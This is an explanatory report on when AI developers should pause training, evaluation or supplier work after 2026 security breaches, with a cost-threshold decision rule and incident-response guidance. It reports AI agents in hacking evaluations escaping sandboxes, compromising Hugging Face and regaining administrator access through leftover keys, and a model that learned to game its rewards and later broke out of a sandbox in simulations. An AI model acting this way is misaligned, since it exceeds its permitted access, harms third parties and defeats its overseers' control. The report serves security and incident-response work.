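# Pausing or continuing AI development after a security breach

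## What can be breached and what can be paused

A company that builds a large AI model depends heavily on chips that it buys or rents and often runs in another company's data centres, free software that volunteers may maintain, and training data bought from outside firms. An intruder who gets into any of these causes a breach, or compromise, which means unauthorised access to a system or alteration of it. The company must then decide whether to stop building the model, stop some of the work, or carry on while its security staff investigate.

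Several companies faced a version of this choice in 2026. Intruders broke into Mercor, which sells training data; Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies; and Hugging Face, a widely used public site for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, each paused some of their work that summer after their own models broke into other organisations' systems. How much a pause achieves depends on which stage of the work the intruder reached, how they got there, and what they did there.

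### From data to release

In a 2024 report for the research institute RAND that is a standard reference on protecting AI models, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define frontier models as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Building one takes months.

AI development starts with data, which includes text, images and code from the public web, licensed collections, and worked examples that vendors pay specialists to write. Developers set some of this data aside for testing. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) illustrates the split with a model that recognises cats. Its developers train it on one set of pictures and then test it on similar pictures that were not in the training set.

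The next stage is pretraining. A training run is one continuous computation, lasting days to months, in which the model practises predicting the data while software adjusts its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Because machines fail during a run that long, engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and training state from which the run can restart.

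The pretrained model then goes through reinforcement learning (RL). It attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Developers call each task, together with its tools and grader, an environment. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, gains in capability come increasingly from refinement after pretraining. The important difference for security is that a model in RL runs code, installs software and sometimes uses the internet, whereas a model in pretraining only processes stored data. Developers therefore confine the model to a sandbox during RL, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an isolated virtual computer that carries out the model's actions.

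Before release, testers use the same sandboxes to measure what the model can do. To assess how dangerous it could be, they often switch off its safeguards and test its full ability. Outside companies do part of this work. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 exercises from a single benchmark, has since added others, and regularly works with partners who supply their own test environments. At release, the developer puts the safeguards in place, copies the weights to the servers that handle customer requests, and ships the apps.

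### The layers underneath

Each stage rests on hardware, software and people, and most of these layers serve several stages at once.

| Layer | What it is | Work that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and firmware | Processors, and the low-level code they load when they start | Everything that computes, pretraining above all |
| Server management | Controllers through which operators start, update or wipe machines remotely | Every job on those machines |
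| Cloud host | The company that owns the data centre and rents out computing | Any stage the developer does not run on its own machines |
| Open-source packages | Free code that engineers, and now AI agents, install as they need it | Every stage, RL and evaluation most often |
| Data vendors | Firms that collect, write or label training material | Data, pretraining and RL |
| Outside evaluators | Firms that test models before release | Evaluation |
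| Staff accounts | The logins and devices of employees, and the automated accounts they set up | Every stage |

A breach rarely stays in the layer where it began. VentureBeat (2026) reported that in March 2026 attackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, an open-source package that many AI teams use to route requests to models, using credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that grant access to a system) they had stolen in an earlier attack. Users downloaded the poisoned versions nearly 47,000 times in the roughly 40 minutes they were available, which led to the Mercor breach. In May another attack published 84 malicious versions of packages from the TanStack project in six minutes. These carried valid proof of origin because the attackers had taken over the project's own release process, so a developer who checked where the code came from would have found nothing wrong. Two days later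 OpenAI confirmed that the attack had compromised two employees' devices and that credentials had leaked from its internal code repositories.

The same thing happened at a cloud provider in the autumn. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that on 23 October criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted research machines for Fireworks. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and ran their own workload on them. Fireworks is also a supplier, and the software company Notion had to tell some of its customers that the Fireworks breaches had reached them.

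Nevo and colleagues identified 38 distinct routes to a model's weights and defined five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of their work by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive is one of them. The routes include discarded electronic equipment and attacks through the equipment an organisation buys, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report. If it is right, neither company can cite its defences as proof that a state-backed intruder failed, and each would have to investigate to find out.

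### Outside intruders and a developer's own agents

Most intruders are people outside the company, even when they use AI. The attacker who entered Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure company, on 26 October 2026 used a framework for AI agents, which are models that take actions such as running commands on their own. According to The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026), the attacker reached production systems on 29 October, and Chainstack detected the intrusion and cut off access on 31 October. The dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its discovery, was five days.

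Nobody directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing some of its models on very hard hacking exercises, and agents that got stuck escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and looked for the answers elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's technical report calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had nothing to "hack out" of, because a mistake in an outside company's test environment had given them internet access, according to its paper *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

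OpenAI's agents looked to Hugging Face like any other outside intruder. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data had been affected. The two companies did not realize they were probably tracing the same incident until 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

The remedy depends on whether the intruder is one of the developer's own AI agents or an outside attacker. A developer can shut down its own agents, and by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Stopping a training run does not remove an outside attacker's access. But when agents escape, the developer has reason to suspect the model as well as the infrastructure.

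Responders may have to act before they know which of the two kinds of incident they face. The alert that led OpenAI to its agents on 19 July showed only unusual calls to an identity system. One kind can also lead to the other. OpenAI's agents created connections that may have exposed a limited part of the company's internal infrastructure to traffic from the internet. Until responders rule out such exposure, the case for stopping work is much the same whoever started the incident.

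### Theft, tampering and footholds

Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension Incident* describes a chain of events at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, that involved all three of the effects that matter here. An intruder obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy records of coding sessions. This was theft, the copying of weights, data or secrets. Some of the records contained credentials, which the intruder used to get into Cursor's own business tools. On 29 October the intruder placed an altered build of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. This was tampering, the alteration of data, code, weights or hardware so that people can no longer rely on the result. The altered build then tried to install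 a hidden means of remote access on users' machines, which would have been a foothold, access that an intruder keeps and can use again.

No pause can bring back stolen weights or the stolen research know-how behind a model. In a later report listing 44 attack routes, RAND considers this know-how harder to protect than weights because it is spread across an organisation. A pause can interrupt copying that is still going on, and it can keep the developer from producing better weights within the intruder's reach. If the intruder has already taken the latest checkpoint and left, pausing because of the theft alone achieves very little. Stolen credentials are an exception because their owner can cancel them, which makes them useless to the intruder.

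A pause does more against tampering. Each further day of training on altered data or code embeds more of the alteration in the weights, and stopping the run prevents that. To remove what is already there, the developer has to return to a checkpoint it can show was saved before the intruder could have altered it. Such rollbacks are ordinary. Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026, though it did so because the model had learned to game its rewards. A rollback works only if the developer knows when the problem began, and tampering can be hard to detect. Sherman points out that the usual defences, access controls and encryption, do not deal with poisoned training data, which developers have to filter out, or with backdoors that an attacker can trigger after release.

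In an experiment, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 RL environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, and no comparison model misbehaved as badly. The flaws in the environments were accidental, but an intruder who could edit environments could presumably introduce similar ones. Because the researchers chose only flawed environments, the experiment doesn't show how few would be enough to cause such behavior.

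An intruder keeps its foothold through a pause unless it is evicted, which means removing every way back in, including stolen credentials that still work. A pause gives defenders time to do this and leaves the intruder less activity to exploit or hide behind. Eviction can easily fall short, as OpenAI found in July. On 5 July it discovered that agents had taken control of the internal service from which its sandboxes fetch software packages. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the known weakness, then resumed evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet through a different flaw. On 19 July agents running another model found key material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage, and made themselves administrators again.

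### Responses from lightest to heaviest

Developers seldom need to stop all work after a breach. Most options between carrying on and stopping completely are partial pauses, which halt only the work most exposed to the compromise.

1. Continue under closer watch. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's responders to an evaluation whose agents were scanning the internal network, and the staff on call advised that the run need not stop. Eight days later came the discovery about the package service. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), counts this period as one of missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Watching is of little use unless somebody has the authority to stop the run and a rule for when to do it. For the most severe alerts OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot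 establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

2. Rotate credentials, that is, cancel them and issue new ones. After the May package attack OpenAI revoked the certificates that vouch for its Mac apps and required users to update by 12 June.

3. Isolate one system. Cursor took its extension marketplace offline after the tampering; the intruder had not reached the editor itself.

4. Suspend one supplier. Meta froze its work with Mercor, and Cursor moved its model traffic off Fireworks.

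5. Hold one run. Suppose a vendor reports that an intruder altered its files in the week a run was reading them. The developer can stop that run at a checkpoint and let runs on other data continue. OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for a different reason, to raise the security of the training environment first, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

6. Stop all work with outside access. OpenAI, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes halting model use in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or reach the internet, then clearing each workload separately.

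7. Hold a release. A developer might finish a model, learn that one of its data suppliers had suffered tampering, and keep the model back while testers look for hidden behaviour. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August, but over the model's hacking ability; Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), reported the company's statement that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack.

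The order is approximate. Dropping a vendor that supplies one small dataset may be less disruptive than isolating a package service that every team depends on, and a developer can combine several steps on the same day. Not every announced pause is a response to a breach. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that he explicitly said no safety incident had caused the delay.

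## Comparing the cost of stopping with the cost of continuing

Most responses to a breach stop only part of the work, so a developer has to judge how much stopping is worth its price. A simple rule makes the judgement explicit. It needs three estimates:

- p, the probability that the suspicion is right, meaning that an intruder is still present or has tampered with the work
- K, the cost of a pause, which consists of idle computing and lost time
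- H, the extra harm that continuing adds if the suspicion is right

A developer that stops pays K whether or not there is an intruder. A developer that continues pays nothing if the suspicion is wrong. If the suspicion is right, the developer suffers H and must also redo the contaminated work, which costs about K. The expected cost of continuing, which is the cost of each outcome weighted by its probability, is therefore p(K + H). Stopping is cheaper when K is less than p(K + H), which means when

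p > K / (K + H).

H should include only the harm that a pause would prevent. It excludes harm from weights already copied and from anything an intruder who still has access can do while training is paused. A developer that counts all the damage from the breach in H will pause too readily.

If H is zero, the threshold is 1, and p can never exceed it. The risk of wasting computing on contaminated work therefore never justifies a full stop alone, because stopping is certain to lose the computing that continuing only puts at risk. A developer might still move its machines to work that the intruder cannot have touched, but that is a partial pause, which loses less than K because the machines stay in use.

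### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer trains on 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing for AI, at $3 an hour each, or $7.2m a day. Suppose also that lost time costs $5m a day. This second figure depends on what the developer's lead over its competitors is worth, and is much harder to defend than the GPU bill. The cost of a ten-day pause, K, is then $122m.

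If H is $500m, the developer should stop when p exceeds 122/622, or about 20%. If H is $5bn, perhaps because the intruder is close to the weights of an unreleased flagship model, the threshold falls to 2.4%.

If p is 5% and H is $500m, continuing has an expected cost of 5% of $622m, or $31m, while a full stop costs $122m. A partial pause that halts 10% of the work and removes 80% of H has an expected cost of about $23m. The halted work costs $12m for certain. If the suspicion is right, the developer also has to redo the 90% that continued, at $110m, and suffers the remaining $100m of H. A 5% chance of losing that $210m adds $10.5m.

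| p | H | Continue | Partial pause | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500m | $31m | $23m | $122m |
| 20% | $500m | $124m | $54m | $122m |
| 5% | $5bn | $256m | $68m | $122m |
| 20% | $5bn | $1,024m | $234m | $122m |

With H at $500m, the partial pause is the cheapest of the three options when p is between about 3% and 52%. With H at $5bn, it is cheapest when p is between 0.3% and 10%, and a full stop is cheapest above 10%.

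This advantage depends on which 10% of the work is halted. If that work accounted for only 20% of H, the partial pause would cost $38m, more than carrying on. In the first row of the table, a partial pause is worth doing only if it removes at least 46% of H. Removing that much is plausible when the danger lies mainly in work that runs code or connects to the internet, as OpenAI judged when it halted such workloads in its research clusters, but much less plausible when the intruder has reached a management system that every machine shares.

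The probability of an escape that justifies stopping is lower for very small workloads than for large ones. If an evaluation uses 1,000 GPUs, stopping it for a day wastes $72,000 of computing. If an escape would do $10m of harm, the developer should stop the evaluation once the probability of an escape, p, exceeds 0.7%. On these figures, OpenAI's staff would have had to be more than 99% sure that the network scanning of 27 June was harmless to justify continuing that evaluation.

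The pause may also last longer than ten days. Recovering from an incident now often takes weeks or months, where it used to take a day or two, according to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A 30-day pause would cost $366m, and if H stayed at $500m the threshold would rise to 42%. A developer that expects a long investigation therefore has more reason to look for a narrower measure than a full stop.

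### The value of waiting for information

So far the example has treated the pause as a single decision to stop for ten days. In practice a developer can stop today and reconsider tomorrow, when its investigators know more. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about building factories and clearing land.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) describes a firm that can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever and has no other use. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's output is worth $1,100 on average, so building now gains $300. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the opportunity is worth $386 today, even though the firm gives up a year's sales.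 The extra $86 is the value of being able to decide later.

Pindyck shows that this value arises only when the firm cannot undo the investment and can still make it later. The benefit of knowing the price must also outweigh the sales lost by waiting, so the firm would do better to build at once if the factory cost less than $642.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, had already made a similar argument about developing wild land whose future value nobody yet knows. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later compared this with the account that Dixit and Pindyck gave in their 1994 book on investment and found the two formally equivalent. In both, the value of waiting is the average result when one chooses after learning the facts, minus the best average result available when one has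 to choose beforehand. (OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the organisation's manual on cost-benefit analysis, follows later work that treats the two ideas as distinct but related, a difference that does not affect the argument here.)

With p at 5% and H at $500m, a developer that could learn at once whether the intruder was there would stop only if it was, at an average cost of 5% of $122m, or $6m. Carrying on without knowing costs $31m, so the information is worth at most $25m to a developer that would otherwise carry on. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that the value of waiting cannot exceed the value of information in the overall decision. Such a developer should therefore pay at most $25m for the chance to find out, which is the cost of about two days of a full stop.

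If the investigation will settle the question in two days, whether a two-day stop is justified depends on how the harm arrives. If the harm builds up evenly over the ten days, continuing for two of them risks a fifth of it, and the threshold for stopping is the same 20% as before. If the whole $500m could happen at any moment, because the intruder is within reach of the weights, the threshold for a two-day stop drops to 4.7%. For a one-hour stop, which costs about half a million dollars, it drops to 0.1%. A suspicion far too weak to justify a ten-day stop can therefore justify a stop of a few hours, provided somebody can find something out in that time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts fits this reasoning fairly well, because it applies to a single activity, so K is small, and an escaped agent can do its damage quickly.

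Fisher and the OECD both point out that delay has no value beyond the harm it prevents if nobody learns anything from it. This rules out a pause whose only purpose is to look careful. If a developer halts its cluster but has no investigators able to examine it, the pause may still prevent some harm, but waiting adds nothing more.

A pause also causes an irreversible loss, because the developer cannot recover the lost days. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* describes the same conflict in environmental policy, where sunk costs are a reason to act later and permanent damage is a reason to act sooner. After a breach, the loss from a pause usually grows by a roughly known amount each day and stops growing when the pause ends, whereas the developer cannot undo the copying of its weights or predict how large the resulting loss will be. This favours a short pause that the developer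 renews or ends as evidence comes in. Competition favours continuing, and Pindyck accepts that a firm may be unable to wait when a rival is about to enter its market.

The option to decide later can have a large effect on whether it makes sense to commit now. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) ran simulations with reasonable parameters in which a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Their model concerns projects whose value drifts up and down over the years, so the factor of two does not carry over to a breach, but the result suggests that a developer could make a serious mistake by ignoring the option to wait.

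The theory fits a breach poorly in one respect. Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whatever the decision maker does. After a breach, the decision changes what the developer can learn. Machines that keep running may destroy traces of the intruder, and a developer that shuts the intruder out can no longer watch what it does. Responders therefore have to ask which course will teach them more.

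### Containing the intruder or watching first

Systems that keep running overwrite evidence. Memory changes constantly, new log entries replace old ones, and training software commonly deletes older checkpoints to save space. This seems to favor stopping immediately, but a hurried stop can also destroy evidence.

*Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists common mistakes in responding to a breach. One is to start repairing affected systems before saving the data on them, which can lose whatever was in memory. Another is to reset passwords early, since the intruder probably has several credentials and will switch to another. Blocking the intruder's servers is also a mistake, because the intruder can easily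 replace them and the defenders can then no longer monitor the activity. An intruder who realises they have been detected may hide their tracks or do something worse, such as setting off ransomware. CISA advises responders to collect evidence first and then act without alerting the intruder.

That advice is a real objection to a sudden stop, but the rule can account for it. Suppose stopping would provoke an intruder into doing an extra $200m of damage. The expected cost of stopping then rises by p times $200m, and with H at $500m, the threshold for a full stop rises from 20% to 29%.

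Stopping an AI training run gives an intruder little information, because large runs also halt for hardware failures. A company-wide password reset or a public statement would reveal much more. Stopping also need not destroy evidence, because engineers can end the job but leave the machines on, copy their memory, and move the logs somewhere the intruder cannot reach. A developer that continues the run can at least suspend the automatic deletion of logs and checkpoints, which only requires more storage.

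In NIST's guide, SP 800-61 revision 3, Nelson and colleagues tell responders to weigh quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. They set no fixed rule, but they lean towards containment. They write that most incidents need some form of it, and they suggest that organisations consider letting security tools take some steps automatically, such as halting an infected workload. They note that organisations in some instances steer the attacker into a sandbox and monitor the activity there. They warn that delaying containment to do this can be dangerous, because the attacker could gain more access or compromise other systems in the meantime, and they want the response team to discuss the idea with the legal department first.

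CISA also describes a middle course for defenders who do not want to alert the intruder: they can quietly reduce the permissions of the affected accounts and devices. For an AI developer, that might mean removing those accounts' access to the weights while leaving the rest alone. This reduces the risk of alerting the intruder but does not eliminate it, because the intruder can still notice the change.

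Watching an intruder is useful mainly because it can make the eviction more complete. Suppose, again for illustration, that a developer has confirmed an intruder and has a 50% chance of missing a foothold if it evicts now, but a 20% chance if it watches for two more days. A failed eviction costs $500m, so watching saves $150m on average. If the intruder would do $100m of harm in those two days, watching is worth it. If the intruder could copy the weights in that time, at a cost of $500m, the developer should contain it at once. As with the short pause, the decision depends on whether the harm accumulates or can happen all at once.

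CISA has taken different positions in different circumstances. After intruders tampered with Orion, network-monitoring software made by SolarWinds, CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01* ordered federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately. The agencies knew exactly which product to remove, and there was no secret to protect once the order was public. Removing the intruders from networks they had already entered took longer. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* directs agencies to first work out how far the intrusion extends, then cut the network off from the internet and carry out the remaining steps in a set order. CISA warns that incomplete work leaves a substantial risk that intruders will stay undetected for a long time.

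CISA (2021) puts the disconnection at three to five days. If all work stopped, that would cost the developer in the example between $37m and $61m, at $12.2m a day. Some work could continue, since pretraining can run without the internet. But CISA's steps also include rebooting every server and rebuilding the ones that the intruder altered, which would interrupt any run on those machines. A developer can plan for this by saving a checkpoint just before the eviction begins.

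### When nobody knows the probability

One objection to the rule is that developers can rarely estimate p. Companies do not publish enough about their breaches for anyone to calculate how often a given kind of alert turns out to be real, and each developer has had few serious incidents to learn from. Nelson and colleagues call determining the magnitude of an incident one of the most challenging parts of the response. H is no easier to estimate, particularly when the loss is a stolen model that does not yet have a price.

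The developer only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold. In the example with H at $500m, responders who think that p is between 2% and 10% can reject a full stop without arguing about where in that range it falls. They can also calculate how large H would have to be to justify stopping. At a p of 5%, a ten-day stop pays for itself only if H exceeds about $2.3bn. Executives may find it easier to say whether the harm could plausibly be that large than to agree on a probability.

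Responders can also revise p systematically as evidence arrives. Suppose they initially put the chance of an intruder at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. They then receive an alert that is 50 times as likely when an intruder is present as when there is none. The odds become 50 to 99, and p rises to about 34%. The factor of 50 is itself a judgement, but a narrower one, and engineers who know how often the alert fires for harmless reasons can debate it sensibly.

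A low p is reliable only if somebody has looked in the places where the intruder would be. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search leads an organisation to underestimate an incident, which can then continue on systems that nobody is monitoring. CISA's SolarWinds guidance set a default instead of a probability. Agencies in the most serious category that could not confirm that all account activity was harmless had to assume that the intruder held the highest-level credentials on the affected server. An AI developer could adopt the same default for its most valuable systems and use estimates elsewhere.

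Some people would reject averages when the worst outcome is a catastrophe. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), a law review article on regulating risk, argues for special precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. Averaging does respond to large harms, since an H of $100bn would lower the threshold for a ten-day stop to about 0.1%. But it has two weaknesses here. A company ruined by one loss cannot make up for it with better luck later. Much of the harm may also fall on other people, for example if criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals, so a company that counts only its own losses will set H too low.

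A developer that stopped whenever there was a small chance of a terrible outcome would never train anything, because no developer can be certain that it has no intruder, especially a capable one. It seems better to reserve precaution for a few worst cases that the developer names in advance, such as theft of a model that could help people cause mass harm. In those cases, it can take narrow action on weak evidence. Sunstein recommends that regulators who face irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood buy an "option" to prevent it later. For a developer, the least disruptive such option may be to cut off access to the stored weights for a day while the rest of its work continues.

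### Pauses that an attacker provokes

An enemy could exploit a developer's predictable rule for stopping by faking signs of a breach. In the example, if false signs can push p past 20%, somebody who spends $1m producing them can cost the developer $122m. A competitor or a hostile government could have reason to try, and so could an extortionist who wants payment for a theft that never happened. The 2026 breaches described above were real intrusions, so they don't show how developers would handle a fake one.

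Evidence of a breach is weaker if a hoaxer could have faked it. The alert described earlier is 50 times as likely when an intruder is present, so it raises p from 1% to about 34%. If a hoaxer could easily produce the same alert, it might be only five times as likely with a real intruder, and it would raise p to only about 5%. The developer should then look for other evidence before it stops everything.

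Signs of a breach deserve less weight when they are easier to fake. Anyone can claim on a forum to have stolen a model, or send a worried message that appears to come from a supplier. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations take such outside reports seriously, and also that they first verify that an incident has occurred. Checking a supplier's warning through a known contact takes minutes. A strange file on an internal server is stronger evidence, because whoever put it there had to get in. Even if the file is a decoy, the breach is real and the developer has to evict the intruder. But the developer may misjudge the extent of the breach, for instance by scrapping weeks of training because an intruder with access to one minor server left something that looked like evidence of tampering.

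Discounting doubtful signs too heavily is also a mistake, because a real intruder benefits when the victim dismisses the alarm as a hoax. A graduated response handles this better than scepticism. If the developer first responds to a doubtful sign by halting 10% of the work for two days, a successful hoax costs it about $2.4m, and investigators can use those two days to determine whether a longer stop is necessary. The attacker can repeat the hoax, and enough false alarms would amount to a full stop. But each attempt gives investigators another chance to trace it, and an alert that has already proved false several times changes p much less the next time.

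## Pausing work with a breached supplier

A developer often learns of a breach from a supplier whose machines it cannot inspect. It then has to decide, based on little more than the supplier's account, whether to keep sending data and buying services. Customers of Mercor and Fireworks AI faced that decision in 2026, and their responses varied.

### The LiteLLM release and the breach at Mercor

The Mercor breach began with the poisoned versions of LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in the project's automated release process. On 24 March 2026 the attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the code stole credentials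 and spread to Kubernetes clusters (groups of servers managed together). FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI.

Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), give the same figure as the first notice, about 40 minutes, and add that the team and PyPI had deleted both versions by 16:00 UTC. But *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* (2026), an analysis by the security company Integrity360, puts PyPI's block on downloads at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first release. A company checking whether it installed a bad version should use the longer window, because searching two more hours of installation records takes little effort. VentureBeat reported nearly 47,000 downloads in the 40 minutes, but that figure probably overstates the number of victims,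 since automated systems often download the same package many times.

LiteLLM's maintainers paused all new releases while they investigated. This was the most useful pause in the episode because it protected every user, including those who had not heard about the attack. Some customers did not need to pause because they ran LiteLLM's ready-made image, a packaged copy of the software with everything it needs to run. The image uses fixed versions of each component, so these customers never received the poisoned code.

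Mercor, which investors valued at $10bn, confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The attack exposed personal data, and a class action over the breach covers more than 40,000 people. The breach also exposed information about how leading labs train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A data vendor's files can reveal this because a lab's instructions to the people writing its examples describe what the lab wants the model to learn.

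### What Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did

In early April, WIRED broke the news that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to two sources, and that other labs were reconsidering their relationships with the company. OpenAI did not halt its Mercor projects. Benzinga's *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Major Breach* adds that OpenAI was investigating and reviewing what had happened to its proprietary datasets, and that a spokesperson said the breach in no way affected user data. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also opened an investigation, but this doesn't show whether it suspended work with Mercor.

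Meta did not immediately respond to Benzinga's request for comment, so its reasons can only be inferred. All three labs were dealing with the same intruder at Mercor, so the chance that the intruder still had access was about the same for each of them, although they may have estimated it differently. The labs could differ a great deal in how much they would lose by stopping and how much more they could lose by continuing.

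The rule for pausing a training run changes slightly here. Theft does not spoil data, so a lab that keeps working with the supplier has no work to redo if the suspicion proves right. The lab should suspend work with the supplier when p, the probability that the intruder still has access, exceeds K / H. K is now the harm from doing without the supplier, and H is the harm from the theft of whatever the lab would send or receive in the meantime.

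Suppose a week without new data costs a lab $1m in delay, and losing a week's worth of new material to an intruder would cost it $8m. The lab should suspend work if p is above 12.5%. Another lab faces the same $8m loss but has a second vendor ready to take over, so a week's suspension costs it only $200,000 and its threshold is 2.5%. If p is 10% for both labs, the first should continue and the second should stop. A third lab has the same $1m delay cost as the first but buys only routine data, and losing a week's worth to an intruder would cost it $1.5m. It should continue unless p is above 67%.

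These figures exclude tampering, which would force a lab that had trained on altered examples to redo that work. The reports on Mercor describe theft, but until a vendor can rule out tampering, a lab can let it keep working and store new deliveries without training on them. This partial pause doesn't protect against theft, because the vendor still holds whatever the lab sends it.

If a lab suspends work indefinitely without saying what would end the suspension, the vendor does not know what to fix, and the lab may drift into ending the relationship without ever deciding to. Meta could reasonably have asked Mercor to show that it had removed the poisoned package, replaced every credential the code could have reached, and had outside investigators look for any access the attackers still had. The specialists whom data vendors pay to write the material may also have no work while a customer's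 project is on hold. A lab that counts only its own losses will leave theirs out of K.

### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks, which some customers use for training as well as for running models, detected the first breach on 6 October 2026. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said that somebody had used internal credentials to reach the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Environment variables are settings where software often keeps passwords and keys. Fireworks had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), which covers at least 14 platforms for AI programmers that had reported incidents since the start of October, still gave that account on 7 November.

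Two days later Fireworks published a much wider account. Its investigators had found that the October intruder reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. Fireworks had earlier found no evidence of access to three things, and the intruder had in fact reached two of them, models and training data, if the datasets included training data. Customers had relied on the narrower description for about a month.

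Fireworks also announced the second breach, which came through its cloud provider, on 9 November. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Inc. Russia reports that the exposed material included model weights and datasets and that Fireworks noticed the suspicious activity on 24 October, the day the intruders reached its machines and 16 days before the announcement.

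Fireworks' first bulletin may have been accurate when the company wrote it, and a competent investigation could have led the company to change its description. Fireworks hired Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, to examine the breach. But when a bulletin reports no evidence of access to training data, a customer cannot tell whether investigators searched thoroughly or had not yet looked in the right place. Customers still had to decide what to do during those weeks, and one that waited for the complete account would have stayed connected through the breach of 24 October.

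### Uber, Notion and Cursor

Fireworks told Uber on 9 October that hackers had used its internal credentials to get into Uber's account. Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* reports that Uber cut its data connections immediately and found on 13 October that the hackers had accessed personal information about its drivers. Uber's notice to California's attorney general is dated 10 November. Filings in three states cover at least 7,870 people, while Inc. Russia puts the total at almost 150,000 drivers. Inc. Russia also groups Uber with the victims of the cloud provider breach, but Uber had confirmed its loss ten days before that breach began.

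Uber's finding seems to conflict with Fireworks' first bulletin. Uber knew that intruders had taken personal records from its account four weeks before Fireworks publicly acknowledged that they had reached datasets. Either Fireworks had not updated its public statement to match Uber's finding, or it did not count the driver records as training data or queries. In both cases, a customer relying on the bulletin would not have learned that intruders had taken another customer's records.

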